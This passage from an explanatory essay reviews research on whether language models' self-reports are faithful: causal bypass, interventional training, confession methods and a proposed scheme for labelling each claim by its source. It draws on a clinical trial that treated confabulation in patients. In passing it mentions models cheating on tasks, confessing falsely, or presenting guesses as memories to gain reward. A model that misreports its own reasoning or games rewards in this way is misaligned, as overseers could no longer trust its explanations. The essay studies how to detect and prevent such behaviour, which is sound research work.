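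But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with similar activations, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations. For this reason, Singh and colleagues object that it results from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection. The model under study also stayed fixed while its copy learned to explain it, so this was not strictly self-report.

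Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used a more revealing test in *Introspective Coupling*. They asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint, and trained it on correct replies. Training also changed how the model responded to hints, so some of the replies it had learned from no longer described its behaviour. A model that had only memorised what to say about itself would keep giving those outdated replies.

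When the old reply and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct and 63% in one about refusing requests. Training also penalised the model for changing its ordinary answers. Without that penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The researchers also moved activations from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across locations in the network, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. So the explanation had come to depend on much of the same processing as the answer. The model could still have replied correctly by working out what it would answer without the hint, which would not require observing how it reached its earlier answer. Guo and colleagues claim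 only that the model can describe its behaviour.

The closest equivalent of the heart drug is an experiment in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned small models to report a single number from their own processing, such as how active one neuron was at a given word. On new text, the reports closely tracked the real values. But when the researchers replaced the value with another while the model was running, the reports no longer tracked it at all for neurons in later layers and words further from the question.

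The models had learned to predict the number from other information that usually went with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. To prevent it, they also replaced values during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacements. Training minimised this total:

w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values + β × drift from the original model

Here w balances the two kinds of error, and β sets how strongly training limits other changes to the model. This method removed most of the bypass while keeping reports on natural values as accurate as before. Its advantage was largest on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali, where the shortcuts learned in conventional training were less reliable.

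Tang and colleagues count a report as faithful only if it passes both tests, because a model that does well only on natural values may be inferring them from the text, and one that does well only on replaced values may be detecting that something is odd. They have succeeded only with small models and simple signals, and a model trained to report on some neurons could not report on others. It is unknown whether the method would work for something as complex as the reason for a decision.

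Accurate self-reports may also appear later in training than good performance. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model's self-reports became faithful suddenly, long after it had learned to make the decisions they described. Developers who check only whether a model has learned a task could therefore stop training while its explanations are still invented.

Researchers could use the same kind of control to test a trained confidence rating. They would leave the question and answer unchanged, alter the activations that predict whether the answer is right, and check whether the rating moved. In Afendulev and colleagues' cache experiments, reports of "context" or "knowledge" passed a test like this without special training. Confessions would need a comparable test, because a model might learn to confess on any task where models usually cheat, whether or not it has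 cheated.

### Treating confabulation in patients

Clinicians have also tried to train people to stop confabulating. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a trial with 20 patients at a hospital in Granada, all of whom acted on their false memories. Ten received nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited three weeks without any. Five of the waiting group were later treated.

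In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and photographs from their own lives, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. They also said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it had come from the therapist or from themselves. The therapist then corrected every error by showing the original material. Patients were also advised, "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing".

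The researchers measured the results in separate sessions without feedback, using new material.

| Average number per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Right answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Source errors | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

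The treated patients replaced false memories with true ones. The number of questions they left unanswered hardly changed, so they did not improve by keeping quiet. Their relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten no longer acted on confabulations in daily life and the tenth did so only occasionally.

The trial was small and not randomised. The researchers assigned patients first in order of arrival and later by where they lived, and registered the trial after they had the results. The waiting group received no alternative therapy, so attention from a therapist could explain part of the improvement. The claim that the benefit lasted 18 months is based on one patient.

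The trial also doesn't show which part of the treatment worked. Patients practised naming sources, but they also received feedback, learned to be cautious and practised paying attention. Confabulations fell by 73% and source errors by 51%, so better source monitoring may not account for the whole improvement. Patients may have become better at naming sources because they were recalling more real items.

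The researchers think the patients recovered too quickly for the treatment to have repaired damaged abilities. They suggest that the patients could still check their memories but had not been doing so. A model with an unused signal is in a similar position, and rewarding caution might likewise make it use that signal. But the patients had recently seen the material and could recall more of it once they took care. A model cannot recall a thesis title it never learned, however careful it is, so it should decline to give one.

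### Labelling claims by source

An approach based on source monitoring would train a model to mark where each claim came from as well as how confident it is. The model might label a claim as read in the context, recalled from training, inferred or guessed. A reader would then know whether to open the document, look the fact up or check the reasoning. In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment, asking people about sources made the misinformation effect disappear.

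To train such labels, researchers need examples where they know the right one. Some are easier to construct than others.

| Label | How to build an example |
|---|---|
| Read | Put a fact in the context that the model cannot know otherwise |
| Recalled | Ask for a fact that the model reliably gives without a document |
| Inferred | Teach the model two invented facts and ask for a conclusion that needs both |
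| Guessed | Ask for an invented fact that appeared nowhere in training |

The reward for a correct label would have to be separate from the reward for a correct answer, as in the confessions method. Otherwise a model could earn more reward by presenting a lucky guess as a memory. Readers would still have to check correctly labeled claims, because a model that repeats a common misconception from its training text should label it "recalled".

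Researchers have tested parts of this scheme. Khalifa and colleagues' source-aware training and Huang and colleagues' Active Indexing taught models to cite particular documents, while Afendulev and colleagues asked models without such training to choose between "context" and "knowledge". Neither approach separates a recalled fact from a guess, the distinction that matters most for fabrication. Damani and colleagues' confidence ratings come closer to doing so, but a low rating can mean either that the model is guessing or that it has read an unclear document.

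For a fuller test, researchers could train a model on all four labels and then test it on topics that training did not cover. They could give it the same question and answer in runs with different histories, for example one where it had read the fact and another where it had learned the fact during fine-tuning. They could then swap the stored activations between runs, as Afendulev and colleagues did. If the labels changed with the swapped activations, they would depend on information the model had stored about the source. If the labels stayed the same, the model would have learned only which label usually suits that kind of claim.
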